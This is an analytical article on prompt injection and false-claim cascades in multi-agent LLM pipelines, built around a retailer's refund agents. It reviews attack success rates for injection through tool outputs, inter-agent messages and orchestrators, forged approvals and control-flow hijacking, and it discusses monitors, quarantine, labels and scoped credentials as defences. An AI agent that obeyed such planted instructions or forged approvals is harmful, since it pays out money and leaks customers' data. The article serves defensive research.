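The researchers tested the defence on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, against both plain and disguised attacks. The table also includes three simpler defences. An output counts as usable only if it completes the task without the false claim.

| Defence | False claim kept out | Usable output | Tokens per usable output | Seconds per usable output |
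|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail, which checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| A guard that checks routing | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Lineage graph, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Lineage graph, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Lineage graph, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

AGrail and the routing guard kept many false claims out largely by preventing the agents from finishing their work. For the retailer, this would replace one harm with another, because honest customers would not get their refunds. The lineage graph did much better on average, but some of its results were weak. On LangGraph, the Speed setting kept out only 58.3% of the claims presented as compliance, and each of the three settings kept out 76.7% of the security warnings.

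Detecting false claims without blocking them barely helped. Without its blocking step, the Strict setting kept out the false claim in 3.1% of runs, against 2.2% with no defence. It also used more tokens than any other variant in that comparison, presumably because it kept checking claims it wasn't going to block.

The defence needs a reliable source to check claims against, and the researchers supplied one. If the retailer used its own knowledge base instead, the defence could check the fake notice against the notice itself and accept it. The tests also didn't include adaptive attackers like those who beat the defences Nasr and colleagues tested.

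### One false policy, two endings

A company can know every link in its pipeline and still fail to predict what one false message will do. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same input can produce different reports. Small changes of wording can also have large effects. In attacks on MetaGPT's data-analysis tasks, the plain claim succeeded in 11.7% of runs and the compliance version in 98.3%. Some systems choose the route during the run, as AutoGen does when it uses the conversation so far to pick the next agent to speak, so one altered sentence can change which agents read it. Summaries can drop a doubt that would have stopped the claim, and stored notes may give the same message a different effect next month.

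Suppose someone uses a stolen staff account on Friday evening to add a fake notice of a 365-day refund window. An honest customer then asks to return a $48 kettle that arrived 200 days ago. The policy agent's search returns both the notice and the genuine 30-day rule.

In one ending, the policy agent reports that the two documents disagree and that the longer window appeared only that day. The front agent refers the question to an employee. On Monday she finds that nobody approved the notice, deletes it and has the account locked. The customer waits three days before being refused, but the company pays out no money.

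In the other ending, the policy agent reports the newer rule. The front agent tells the refunds agent that the request satisfies the policy, and the refund goes through. The front agent records in the case notes that this customer has a 365-day window. The messaging agent emails him a receipt that mentions the new policy. Forty other customers get similar refunds over the weekend, some because a friend showed them the email.

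In this ending too, an employee deletes the notice on Monday, and the policy agent goes back to reporting a 30-day refund window. A month later, one of the forty customers asks for another late refund. The refunds agent finds the 365-day window in her case notes and pays.

The two endings differ because of one sentence in the policy agent's first report, and the same model could have written either version. In the second ending, the number of affected agents barely changed after the first customer, but the cascade grew as the front agent applied the rule to more people. It continued after its source was removed because the front agent had written the rule down.

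### Monitors that examine the graph of messages

A monitor that reads messages one at a time can miss a pattern across several agents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, describe a monitor that looks at the whole conversation as a graph, in which agents are points and messages are the lines between them. After each round, it does the following:

1. It turns each agent's messages into vectors, as search software does with passages.
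2. A graph neural network, a model trained on such graphs, combines each agent's vector with those of the agents that sent it messages, and estimates the probability that an attacker has compromised it.
3. The monitor quarantines suspects by cutting their outgoing links, so other agents no longer receive their messages.

In one test with a chain of agents running GPT-4o-mini, the success rate of prompt injection attacks rose from 29.1% to 45.9% over three rounds of conversation. With the monitor, it was 27.5% after three rounds. In a test of attacks through tools, the success rate rose from 3.1% to 36.5% without the monitor but was 3.0% with it. In both tests, quarantine prevented nearly all of the growth but left the success rate close to its starting level.

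These results come from older models, and the monitor was trained on attacks that the researchers had generated. In the prompt attacks, they had instructed certain agents to spread misinformation. The retailer's policy agent would be harder to spot because it would report a false rule the same way it reports genuine ones.

A monitor that covers only the messages between agents will also miss a false rule that the refunds agent reads in the case notes. Yang and colleagues note that a central monitor may cover more of the pipeline but depends on complete and trustworthy logs, while a local one may record detailed behaviour in only a small part of it. They also describe SAIGuard, which is designed to predict how a message would change the receiving agent and can block the message before delivery. Early blocking matters for payments because a monitor that acts at the end of a round may cut off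 the refunds agent after it has paid.

Quarantining the policy agent would stop its correct answers along with the false one, and quarantining the front agent would shut down customer service. An attacker who wanted to disrupt the shop might make the front agent look compromised. A narrower response, such as removing one document from search or pausing refunds for orders more than 30 days old, would leave most customers unaffected.

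### What remains after the spread stops

Yang and colleagues distinguish containment, which stops harmful influence from reaching anything new, from recovery, which restores what it has already changed. They found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention or containment. To recover, a system has to find everything derived from the false message, withdraw any permission it led to, repair the stored text and then verify that the original problem is gone.

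After the second ending, the retailer would have to trace and reverse at least the following:

| What remains | How to find it | What the retailer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The notice and any summaries or search indexes made from it | Changes by the stolen account, then every text derived from them | Delete the notice and rebuild the rest |
| False rules in case notes | Cases in which the policy agent retrieved the notice | Rewrite the notes from customers' original messages |
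| Refunds of $48 and other amounts | Payments for orders older than 30 days | Stop pending payments, then decide whether to reclaim completed ones |
| Emails about the new policy | The messaging agent's log | Send a correction, since it can't recall the originals |
| Permissions for refunds that customers haven't yet claimed | The order system's records | Revoke them |
| Credentials and access gained through the stolen account | Login records and changes to permissions | Replace the credentials and remove the access |
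| Changed order and stock records | The software's history of changes | Restore the values and check later changes that relied on them |

Deleting the notice fixes only part of the first row. A credential remains valid until someone revokes it, even if the message that led to it has been deleted. The retailer may also be unable or unwilling to take back money it has refunded. The customers in this example were honest and relied on what the shop told them, so if it reclaimed their refunds, the loss of goodwill could outweigh the money recovered.

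The retailer should close the entry point and pause the affected refunds before it repairs anything. If an employee removes the false rule from the case notes before deleting the notice, the front agent may write it back. If she replaces a stolen password but leaves the intruder logged in, he can add another notice.

Ordinary logs may not be enough to find every affected case. A log can show that the policy agent retrieved the notice at 6:02 and that a refund followed at 6:03, but not whether the notice caused the refund. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluation works and found that 20 examined full records of what the agents did, but only one of those 20 explicitly mapped which events depended on which. They recommend testing a suspected cause by running the task again without it.

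The retailer could do this for its weekend refunds in a copy of the pipeline that can't move money. It would replay each request several times with the notice and several times without it, because results can vary by chance between replays. If a late refund appears only when the notice is present, the notice probably caused it. If the refund also appears without the notice, it may have another cause, such as a genuine exception or a false rule that is still in the case notes.

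## Whether several agents are riskier than one

The retailer could prevent cascades between agents by using only one. That agent would talk to customers, search the knowledge base, read order records, pay refunds and send email. With no handoffs, a customer's claim could not lose the words "the customer says" on its way to another agent, but a stranger's product review would enter the same context window as the description of the payment tool.

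### The case on each side

Adding agents adds channels through which an attack could spread. In the retailer's pipeline, the front agent exchanges messages with four specialists, and the case notes are another channel. A filter on customers' messages doesn't cover any of these channels.

Agents may also trust one another's reports too readily. Wang and Mannby gave models the same forged report in two ways. The models adopted it in 102 of 120 trials when it arrived as a subagent's result, but in only 18 of 39 when it arrived as a message from a peer. Messages between agents also extend an attacker's reach. The policy agent can't send email, but text it retrieves may influence an agent that can.

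A single agent can also be easier to exploit, because an attacker who fools it needs no handoffs. If a review contains a false warranty address, the agent that reads it already has the customer's record and the email tool. In the pipeline, the same address has to pass through two handoffs, and the retailer can make that harder by limiting what the policy agent may return, for example to a number of days. Separation also narrows each agent's permissions, so someone who takes over the policy agent doesn't get the key to the payment software.

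A second agent can be a useful check, but only if it sees the evidence. In a simulation by Wang and Mannby, an attacker deceived one agent, which then reported to another. Five models served as the second agent and answered wrongly in 95% to 98% of trials. When the second agent also received the original record, it made no errors in 780 trials.

If the retailer's front agent forwards everything it receives and its refunds agent accepts it all without checking, the retailer has the drawbacks of separate agents without any added protection.

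### Four roles of interaction

A system of several agents can fail for reasons other than their interaction. Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play in a failure. The last example below is a variation in which the retailer lets two agents vote on large refunds instead of asking an employee.

| Role of interaction | Example at the retailer | Comparison that would detect it |
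|---|---|---|
| Inherited: the failure is much the same without it | A customer lies that a kettle arrived cracked and gets $48 | Send the same lie to one agent with all the tools. It pays about as often. |
| Amplified: it makes a failure more likely, lasting or harmful | A customer claims that a manager approved a late refund, and the front agent writes "refund approved" | Send the same claim to one agent with all the tools. It pays less often. |
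| Composition-induced: the failure appears only when agents or steps combine | A review says to send details of damaged orders to the warranty desk, and a courier's remark gives a false address for that desk | Run the pipeline with each text alone, then with both. Only both together cause a leak. |
| Structurally multi-agent: the failure concerns something only a group can have | Two agents must vote independently on a refund, and an attacker gets one to copy the other | Keep both agents, and compare runs in which they can and can't see each other's votes. |

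The first two comparisons are informative only if the single agent uses the same model and tools, faces the same attack, and is judged by the same definition of failure. The answer can also depend on the model. One model might act on the claim about the manager even in the customer's own words, which would make the failure inherited, while another might act on it only after the front agent has shortened it.

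The warranty example needs an extra test in which one agent reads both texts, because that agent might combine them too. If it did, the leak would depend on combining the texts, not on having several agents. A single-agent test would be meaningless for the voting example, since one agent can't cast two independent votes.

### Few evaluations make the comparison

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution is to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. In 21 of them, the attack had a single-agent counterpart, but only six of the 21 tested it. The other 15 showed that an attack worked on several agents, or compared one multi-agent design with another. They can't tell the retailer whether one agent would have failed just as often. (The review's appendix marks eight works as having a single-agent comparison, not six. The two extra ones may not belong to the group of 21.)

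In 36 works, some of which also belong to the first group, the right test would keep the agents together and change a relation between them, such as who can message whom. Twelve of the 36 did this. Only 18 of the 44 works reported exactly how many agents took part, so it is hard to tell whether the number matters.

The set of agents was fixed in 42 of the 44. The other two let agents create new agents, within limits and under a single administrator. This gap matters little for the retailer's five permanent agents, but it would matter more if the retailer rented its messaging agent from a company that could replace that agent or add others behind it.

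### Harmful tasks with one agent and with several

*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025), one of the six comparisons, tests five multi-agent designs and a single agent on four sets of harmful tasks, all with GPT-4o. The tasks involve harmful code in RedCode, harmful acts on copies of websites in SafeArena, and harmful use of tools in AgentHarm. Agent Security Bench (ASB) adds malicious instructions to an ordinary request, which makes it the closest of the four to an injection at the retailer. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that the agents fully completed.

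| Tasks | One agent | Magentic-One, orchestrator | LangGraph, orchestrator | OpenAI Agents, orchestrator | Swarm, no orchestrator | LangGraph, no orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedCode | 62.5 | 83.7 | 52.8 | 69.8 | 73.0 | 24.5 |
| ASB | 81.5 | 92.5 | 75.6 | 70.7 | 99.0 | 84.0 |
| SafeArena | 46.0 | 33.6 | 16.8 | – | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| AgentHarm | 57.3 | 29.0 | 19.0 | – | 65.9 | 27.6 |

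One dash marks a missing result, and the other marks a result whose published percentages add up to 113%. Several agents completed more harmful tasks than a single agent in 7 of the remaining 18 comparisons, and fewer in the other 11. Arora and colleagues correctly conclude that systems with an orchestrator aren't inherently safer than a single agent, but their figures don't support the view that such systems are inherently riskier either.

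Agents sometimes complete fewer harmful tasks because they fail at them, not because they recognise the harm. On RedCode, LangGraph with an orchestrator completed fewer tasks than the single agent, but it also refused fewer, 11.9% against 27.6%. It looks safer partly because it tried and failed at another 34.9%.

Arora and colleagues attribute some failures to how Magentic-One divides work. Its orchestrator gives specialists one small step at a time, and a specialist told to click a button may not detect the click's purpose. On AgentHarm, though, dividing the work added a second check. The planning stage stopped only 3.5% of the tasks, and specialists stopped another 52%. Even on SafeArena, where the researchers think small steps hid harm the most, Magentic-One completed fewer harmful tasks than the single agent.

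### Private data inside and outside the final answer

In a second comparison, whether several agents are riskier than one depends on where leaks are measured. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) contains 1,000 office scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive fields, and the task needed three of them. Passing on a field that the task didn't need counted as a leak.

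Across five models, final answers leaked private data in 43.2% of single-agent runs and 27.2% of multi-agent runs. But messages between agents leaked it in 68.8% of the multi-agent runs, and 68.9% of those runs leaked it through final answers, messages or shared memory. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned an appointment confirmation with no leaked data.

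The retailer's orders agent might similarly send a customer's whole record when the front agent asked only for a price and a date. A curious employee, a compromised message broker or a misled front agent could then expose more private data, but sending the record between agents isn't the same harm as showing it to a stranger.

Comparing the 68.9% with one agent's result is also unfair. A single agent may read all 29 fields in its own context window, but it sends no messages to other agents in which the test could count a leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues call the final answer the only fair comparison, and groups of agents leaked less there than single agents did. This result is uncertain because they assigned 400 scenarios to single agents and 600 to groups. Each model ran each scenario about once, so single agents and groups probably faced different tasks. The models, which include GPT-4o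 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old.

A third comparison tests agents on ordinary requests, with no malicious user. In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 210 tasks in eight fields, including e-commerce, in single-agent and multi-agent versions. Each task included plausible records or tools that the agents were not supposed to use, and hidden logs recorded whether they did. Most violations involved agents accessing these resources or passing information to each other. Liu and colleagues conclude that collaboration expands the "safety risk surface".

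The same study also found that violations accumulate as a run gets longer, and it states that multi-agent runs are longer. Some of the added risk may therefore come from the extra steps rather than from the agents' interaction. To separate the two, the retailer could compare its pipeline with a single agent that takes about as many steps.

Single agents tend to do better in studies where the users are honest. In Xu and colleagues' office tasks, hierarchies of agents exceeded their authority far more often than single agents did, and Li and Wang's single banking agent had no handoffs in which facts could be lost. The case for a single agent is therefore stronger for a company that mainly fears honest mistakes than for a company that mainly fears planted instructions.

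### Which single agent to compare with

When a pipeline mixes strong and weak models, whether delegation seems to add risk can depend on which model working alone it is compared with. In Wang and Mannby's test of Claude Code with several kinds of forgery, Opus 5's errors rose from 1 to 75 out of 180 when the cheaper Haiku 4.5 did the searching. But Haiku working alone gave the forger's answer to 136 questions, so a company that had been using Haiku for everything would nearly halve its errors by putting Opus in charge and leaving the searching to Haiku.

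With a single false note from a senior archivist, the weaker model, Haiku, failed on 22 questions by itself and the pair failed on 20. In OpenAI's Codex, the weaker model failed on 58 by itself and the pair failed on 44. The pair did at least slightly better than the weaker model each time, but much worse than the stronger one.

Wang and Mannby's headline figure is two errors in 1,080 trials in which a strong model searched alone. This makes the strong models look more reliable than they were, because it covers only four combinations of product and forgery. It leaves out others that often fooled the same models, such as the correction notice that nearly always deceived Codex's strong model.

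The retailer should compare the mixed pipeline with what it would otherwise buy. If it can afford the strong model for every job, that is the useful comparison. If it would otherwise buy one cheap agent, the mixed pipeline could be safer.

### What an attack success rate counts

Thirteen of the 44 works in the audit calculate an attack success rate, but they don't all count the same event. Suppose the retailer tests a false refund rule in 100 runs. The policy agent repeats the rule in 60 of them, the front agent accepts it in 40, and the refunds agent pays in 20. No other agent adopts it. All of these rates are correct:

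- 60% of runs, if success means that any agent adopted the rule.
- 20% of runs, if success means that money left the company.
- 24% of agents, because the five agents had 500 chances to adopt the rule and did so 120 times.

Someone who compared the 60% with another company's 20% might conclude that the retailer's pipeline is three times as vulnerable, although the two are equally vulnerable. The final rate also doesn't show where the attack stopped. A pipeline that blocks the rule at the policy agent and one that blocks it just before payment can both have a 20% attack success rate, but the second has false claims in many more messages and perhaps in its case notes.

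Yang and colleagues recommend stating whether a rate is per agent, per message or per run, and exactly what counts as success. For attacks that spread, they also recommend reporting a rate for each stage. The retailer should separately report how often its pipeline handles honest requests correctly, because a pipeline that refuses every refund would otherwise get a perfect score.

### Fourteen attacks on six agents

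These problems affect how much one can learn from *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, in which Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked a pipeline that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator divides the work among five specialists, one each for retrieving company filings, running calculations in code, analysing data, checking regulatory compliance and writing the output.

The researchers defined 14 kinds of attack and prepared 50 texts for each. They wrote the first examples by hand, used templates to make variants, and revised the texts that failed. An attack succeeded if the target agent did something outside its permitted scope. Only standing instructions protected the agents in these first tests.

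| Where the attack enters | What the attack does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Overrides the orchestrator's instructions | 22% |
| User input | Imitates a system message | 18% |
| User input | Redefines the task while it is running | 16% |
| Tool output | Puts instructions in a retrieved document | 48% |
| Tool output | Puts instructions in an outside service's response | 44% |
| Tool output | Adds fields that contain instructions to a tool's output | 38% |
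| Tool output | Puts instructions in a tool's description | 42% |
| Message between agents | Has a compromised agent put instructions in its answer | 36% |
| Message between agents | Floods the receiver with text to push out its own instructions | 28% |
| Message between agents | Makes an agent's answer look like a system message | 34% |
| Message between agents | Gets an agent to delegate outside the planned route | 26% |
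| Orchestrator | Sends work to the wrong agent | 32% |
| Orchestrator | Corrupts the combined result | 28% |
| Orchestrator | Prevents a compromised job from ending | 24% |

The researchers say that multi-agent systems amplify prompt injection, but they did not test a single agent for comparison. Injection through tool output was the most successful route, with an average success rate of 43%, and a single agent that uses tools is exposed to it too. Their opening example is a tool result containing an instruction for the compliance agent to approve all requests. They say that this kind of failure can't happen with a single model, but one agent with the power to approve requests could read the same result and obey it.

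The paper cites an earlier benchmark in which GPT-4 followed indirect injections 24% of the time. The difference between that figure and the 43% does not measure the effect of having more agents, because the attacks, models and tasks were also different. A proper baseline would be a single agent with all the pipeline's tools and the same documents, tested by counting the same forbidden actions.

The rates also probably overstate the danger from any one model. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported only the highest rate for each attack. If different models did worst on different attacks, the 31.2% average across all 14 attacks is higher than any single model's average. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones resist explicit instructions much better.

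### Four defences and their arithmetic

Paul and Nandy tested four defences, separately and together:

- Software signs each message between agents and attaches a record of its origin. Receivers set aside unsigned messages.
- A filter at every agent checks the format of incoming and outgoing text, looks for instructions and limits length.
- A gateway gives each agent access only to the tools its role requires.
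- A monitor compares the flow of messages with the expected pattern and flags departures from it.

| Defence | User input | Tool output | Messages | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filter at every agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitor of message flow | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
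| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

No single defence works well on every route, which supports using several. In the tests, limiting tools by role stopped every attempt to use a tool that an agent shouldn't have.

The combined result is less certain than it looks. The paper says that 4.2% of attacks still succeed with all four defences on. Averaging the last row over the 14 attacks gives

(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2%.

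Applying the same method to the first row gives the paper's starting figure of 31.2%. The error, if it is one, makes the defences look slightly worse than they do in the table. But some other figures don't fit the stated number of attempts either. Four kinds of attack with 50 texts each make 200 attempts, and 1.2% of 200 would be 2.4 successes.

The result for signing is harder to believe. The researchers say that signing stops three of the four message attacks, including the one in which a compromised agent puts instructions in its answer. However, that agent's software would sign the answer as usual, so signing stops the attack only if the signer is uncompromised. Even if signing did stop all three, flooding the receiver would still succeed 28% of the time, so the average across the four attacks would be 7%, not the reported 2.8%. The filter's reported effect, by contrast, seems too small.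 Its length limit is meant to prevent flooding, yet the average for messages stayed at exactly 31%.

The fixed set of 50 texts per attack is another weakness, as Paul and Nandy acknowledge, because an attacker who knew about the defences could write new texts. They also report a false-alarm rate of 2.3% for the filter's classifier. Their typical job involves 15 messages between agents, so if the rate applies to each message independently, about 30% of legitimate jobs would trigger at least one false alarm (1 − 0.977¹⁵). The retailer would therefore need to decide what happens to a customer's refund when the filter flags a message.

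## Limits enforced outside the model

A filter that classifies messages as hostile or safe can be wrong, and each error either lets an attack through or delays an honest customer's refund. Ordinary code can limit the damage without classifying messages. For example, payment software can cap refunds at the amount a customer paid, and that cap holds no matter how persuasive a message is or which agent it fools.

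Limits enforced outside the model separate proposing an action from authorizing it. Customers need to be able to request refunds, so the retailer can't stop their words from influencing what the refunds agent proposes. But it can keep the payment software from relying on those words when deciding whether to accept a proposal.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states a strict version of this principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action that could do harm. Taken literally, this would rule out every refund, since each one starts with a customer's message. OpenAI's August 2026 guide has a version that is easier to apply, in which untrusted text must not authorise a consequential action on its own. A customer's message may start a refund, as long as something the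 customer can't write, such as the order record, determines whether it is paid.

### How much one mistake can do

The guide defines two measures of potential harm. An agent's effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible after all enforced controls are applied. Its maximum completed effect is the worst outcome it can produce before another person or system must make an independent decision.

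The refunds agent's maximum completed effect can exceed $200 because the $200 limit applies to each refund separately. A customer with ten old orders of $200 could get $2,000 in one evening without any employee seeing a request. If each of the forty later refunds was for a $48 kettle, the fake 365-day refund window would have cost $1,920 over a weekend, with every payment well below the limit. The retailer needs a daily cap on refunds for each customer and another for the whole pipeline.

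An agent's read access can also cause harm. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read the private record and may disclose it by another permitted route.

### Narrow permissions and short-lived credentials

The simplest limit is to give each agent only the tools its job requires. The policy agent can't pay a refund because it has no payment tool. This protection depends on the software that assigns the tools and on whoever decided which tools each agent gets. It doesn't stop an agent from misusing the tools it is supposed to have, which is why role-based limits reduced attacks through tool output only modestly in Paul and Nandy's tests.

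In a defence called Tool Filter, a model reads the user's request and removes the tools that the task doesn't need before the agent reads any outside text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions in emails, files and web pages. Successful injections fell from 152 to 20. The defence would help the retailer less, because its customers write the requests, and mentioning a refund can lead the model to keep the refund tool.

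Credentials can be narrower than tools. At present, the refunds agent's key works for any order up to $200, at any time. Following OpenAI's advice, the retailer could replace it with this procedure:

1. When a signed-in customer requests a refund, software creates a task token that records who asked, which agent is acting and for what purpose.
2. A trusted service exchanges the token for a credential that allows one action, such as refunding up to $48 on order 5512 within the next five minutes.
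3. The harness presents the credential to the payment software and keeps it out of every model's context window.
4. The payment software checks that the call matches the credential.

Someone who hijacks the refunds agent or copies its credential can then affect only one order, and only for five minutes. The retailer has to trust the service that issues credentials, and that service has to take the customer's identity from the login, not from the front agent's message.

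OpenAI's guide doesn't measure how many tasks such credentials would prevent agents from completing. They would probably block legitimate work that turns out to need more access than was granted, as when a customer mentions halfway through that a second kettle is broken too. OpenAI recommends pausing for a new decision in such cases instead of silently widening access. It also treats stopping a task and revoking its credentials as separate steps, and the retailer needs to do both after an incident.

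### Fixed routes between agents

Even agents with narrow permissions can do damage if an attacker decides which of them acts next. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), a collection of demonstrations from the security company Trail of Bits, describes the control flow between agents as a new dimension of the attack surface. A company can respond by listing the permitted handoffs in advance and having software reject all others. If the retailer's policy agent may only reply to the front agent, a planted review can't make it call on the refunds agent. ServiceNow's discovery feature could have allowed this kind of handoff.

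A fixed list doesn't stop every kind of control-flow hijacking. A courier's false remark about a locked order record could still lead to a refund, because the front agent is allowed to call the refunds agent. The retailer also needs a condition on that route, for example that the customer has requested a refund and the order lookup has succeeded. ControlValve, a defence by some of the researchers who described control-flow hijacking, generates a graph of the calls that agents may make and attaches rules about when each call is appropriate.

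Another way to fix the sequence of actions in advance is to have the model write its whole plan before it reads any outside text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant whose user wants today's schedule sent to his boss. The plan contains one calendar lookup and one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third action or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

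Measurements by Costa and colleagues indicate how much such strictness can reduce task completion. Their strictest agent could pass the results of tool calls to other tools but could never read them, so outside text couldn't influence its choice of action. No injection succeeded, but the agent's completion rate averaged 46.5% across the benchmark's four groups of tasks, compared with 84.3% for an unprotected agent. The loss is largest where the right next step depends on what the agent finds, which is common in customer service. The tests used single agents running on GPT-4o, so the figures don't show how a pipeline with a current model would perform.

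### Quarantined readers

A pipeline can assign untrusted text to a model that has no power to act on it. In the dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, while a privileged model plans the work and uses tools without ever seeing that text. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a label, and the privileged model can use the label to tell a tool to work with the answer without seeing the answer itself.

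If the privileged model does need to see an answer, the software can restrict the answer's form. Suppose a customer asks whether a certain kettle leaks. A quarantined model could read each review and return "leaks", "doesn't leak" or "not mentioned", and code could count the answers. If a review contains an instruction to email order details to a fake warranty address, that instruction doesn't reach the privileged model because it isn't one of the three allowed answers. A reviewer can still falsely claim that the kettle leaks, but a review with planted instructions then has no more influence than an ordinary dishonest one.

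This protection depends on software to enforce the format and on the format being too narrow to carry instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss the drawbacks without measuring them. In this example, the customer learns how many reviewers reported a leak but not that the leak starts at the handle.

One of their case studies is a chatbot for a furniture retailer that answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. They propose two designs. In one, the software compares each message with a list of approved requests and carries out the matching one, so it blocks honest requests that nobody foresaw. In the other, the software deletes the customer's message from the context window after looking up the requested information, so the message can't influence the wording of the reply. They consider injection through the knowledge base unlikely, but only because they assume it contains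 no product reviews.

### Labels that follow untrusted data

Quarantine keeps hostile text away from the planning model but doesn't control where the text ends up. A quarantined model could extract an attacker's email address from a review, and the planning model could use the address even though it never enters that model's context. Information-flow control prevents this by attaching labels to data and checking them before each tool call.

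An integrity label records whether data is trusted, and anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. A confidentiality label can list who may read the data, and anything derived from two sources is readable only by people who may read both. For example, if the customer and the retailer may read an order record, and the supplier and the retailer may read a fault report, then a text that combines them has the label

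{customer, retailer} ∩ {supplier, retailer} = {retailer}.

The software would stop an agent from emailing this text to either the customer or the supplier.

CaMeL, a research system from 2025, applies labels to a fixed plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes how it works:

1. A planning model reads the trusted user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
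2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the call and these records, then allows or denies it.

An injection can change a value, such as an address, but can't add steps to the plan. The policy can then reject an address that came from a review.

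FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, is more flexible because the planning model can read hidden text if needed. If it does, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted, and the software blocks consequential tool calls. The model can avoid this by sending questions about the text to a quarantined model. The table shows results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The last four columns give the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

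| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels and policy checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, policy checks off | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, policy checks on | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent with the same policy checks. Its average completion rate is 50%, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Some of this loss is intended, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Most of the rest comes from the model's mistakes in handling hidden values, and a better model makes fewer. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

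Estimates of how much such systems reduce task performance vary. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all injections on AgentDojo at comparable task performance. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report losses of up to 30% for systems of this type. They also object to the usual comparison, which requires a protected agent to finish without help but lets an unprotected agent take any action. A company that cared about security would have a person approve the unprotected agent's actions.

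Labels work only if people assign them correctly and write sound policies. Both systems also assume that the user is trustworthy, which is a serious problem for the retailer. If it labels customers' messages as trusted, a dishonest customer can write the plan, but if it labels them as untrusted, the usual policy blocks every refund. The most practical solution is to have software reduce each message to a choice from a short menu, such as refund, replacement or delivery status, and to one of the customer's own orders. Costa and colleagues let a policy accept answers of this kind because a choice from a fixed list carries too little information to contain an instruction.

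Agents with zeros in the table can still produce unreliable output. Instructions in an email can lead the quarantined model to write an empty summary, and the policy may allow the agent to send it. FIDES also doesn't fully prevent leaks through an agent's choice of actions. If the retailer's pipeline emails a supplier only when a customer reports an injury, the supplier learns of the injury even from a blank email. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would require blocking almost every outgoing message after an agent has read private data.

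### When the reviewing agent is already compromised

The systems above try to keep hostile text away from the model that makes decisions. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, studied what happens when that has already failed. Their pipeline has four parts:

- The Supervisor is ordinary code that sends each task through the other three in a fixed order.
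- The Researcher retrieves documents and summarises them.
- The Validator approves or rejects the proposed action.
- The Executor carries out approved actions on a database.

The database held the headers of 1,000 emails from the energy company Enron. It was in a sandbox, an isolated environment where actions have real effects but can't harm anything outside. The researchers could therefore count what the pipeline changed instead of relying on what the agents reported.

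Before acting, the Executor requires a signed, single-use token that ties the approval to one task and specific resources. It then runs a policy check that independently determines whether the action is allowed on those resources. This check never reads the retrieved documents or the Validator's reasoning.

The researchers ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times each. They tried two attacks. In the first, which they call memory poisoning, they replaced the Validator with a routine that always forged an approval and, because the attacker held the signing secret, could sign a token for it. In the second, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval, and the Validator had to judge the resulting summary without knowing its source. The table gives the share of unsafe tasks that the Executor carried out.

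| What the attacker can do | No checks | Token only | Policy check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a forged approval in a document | 0% | – | – | 0% |
| Control the Validator and sign tokens | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The dashes mark untested combinations. The tests also left out an attacker who controls the Validator but lacks the signing secret, the case where the token should matter most. The two middle results come from a single run of the 60 tasks.

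The token made no difference against an attacker who had the signing key, because he could sign his own approvals. The policy check stopped every attack on its own. If the retailer's approvals carried signed tokens and someone stole the key, the payment software would still need to look up the order.

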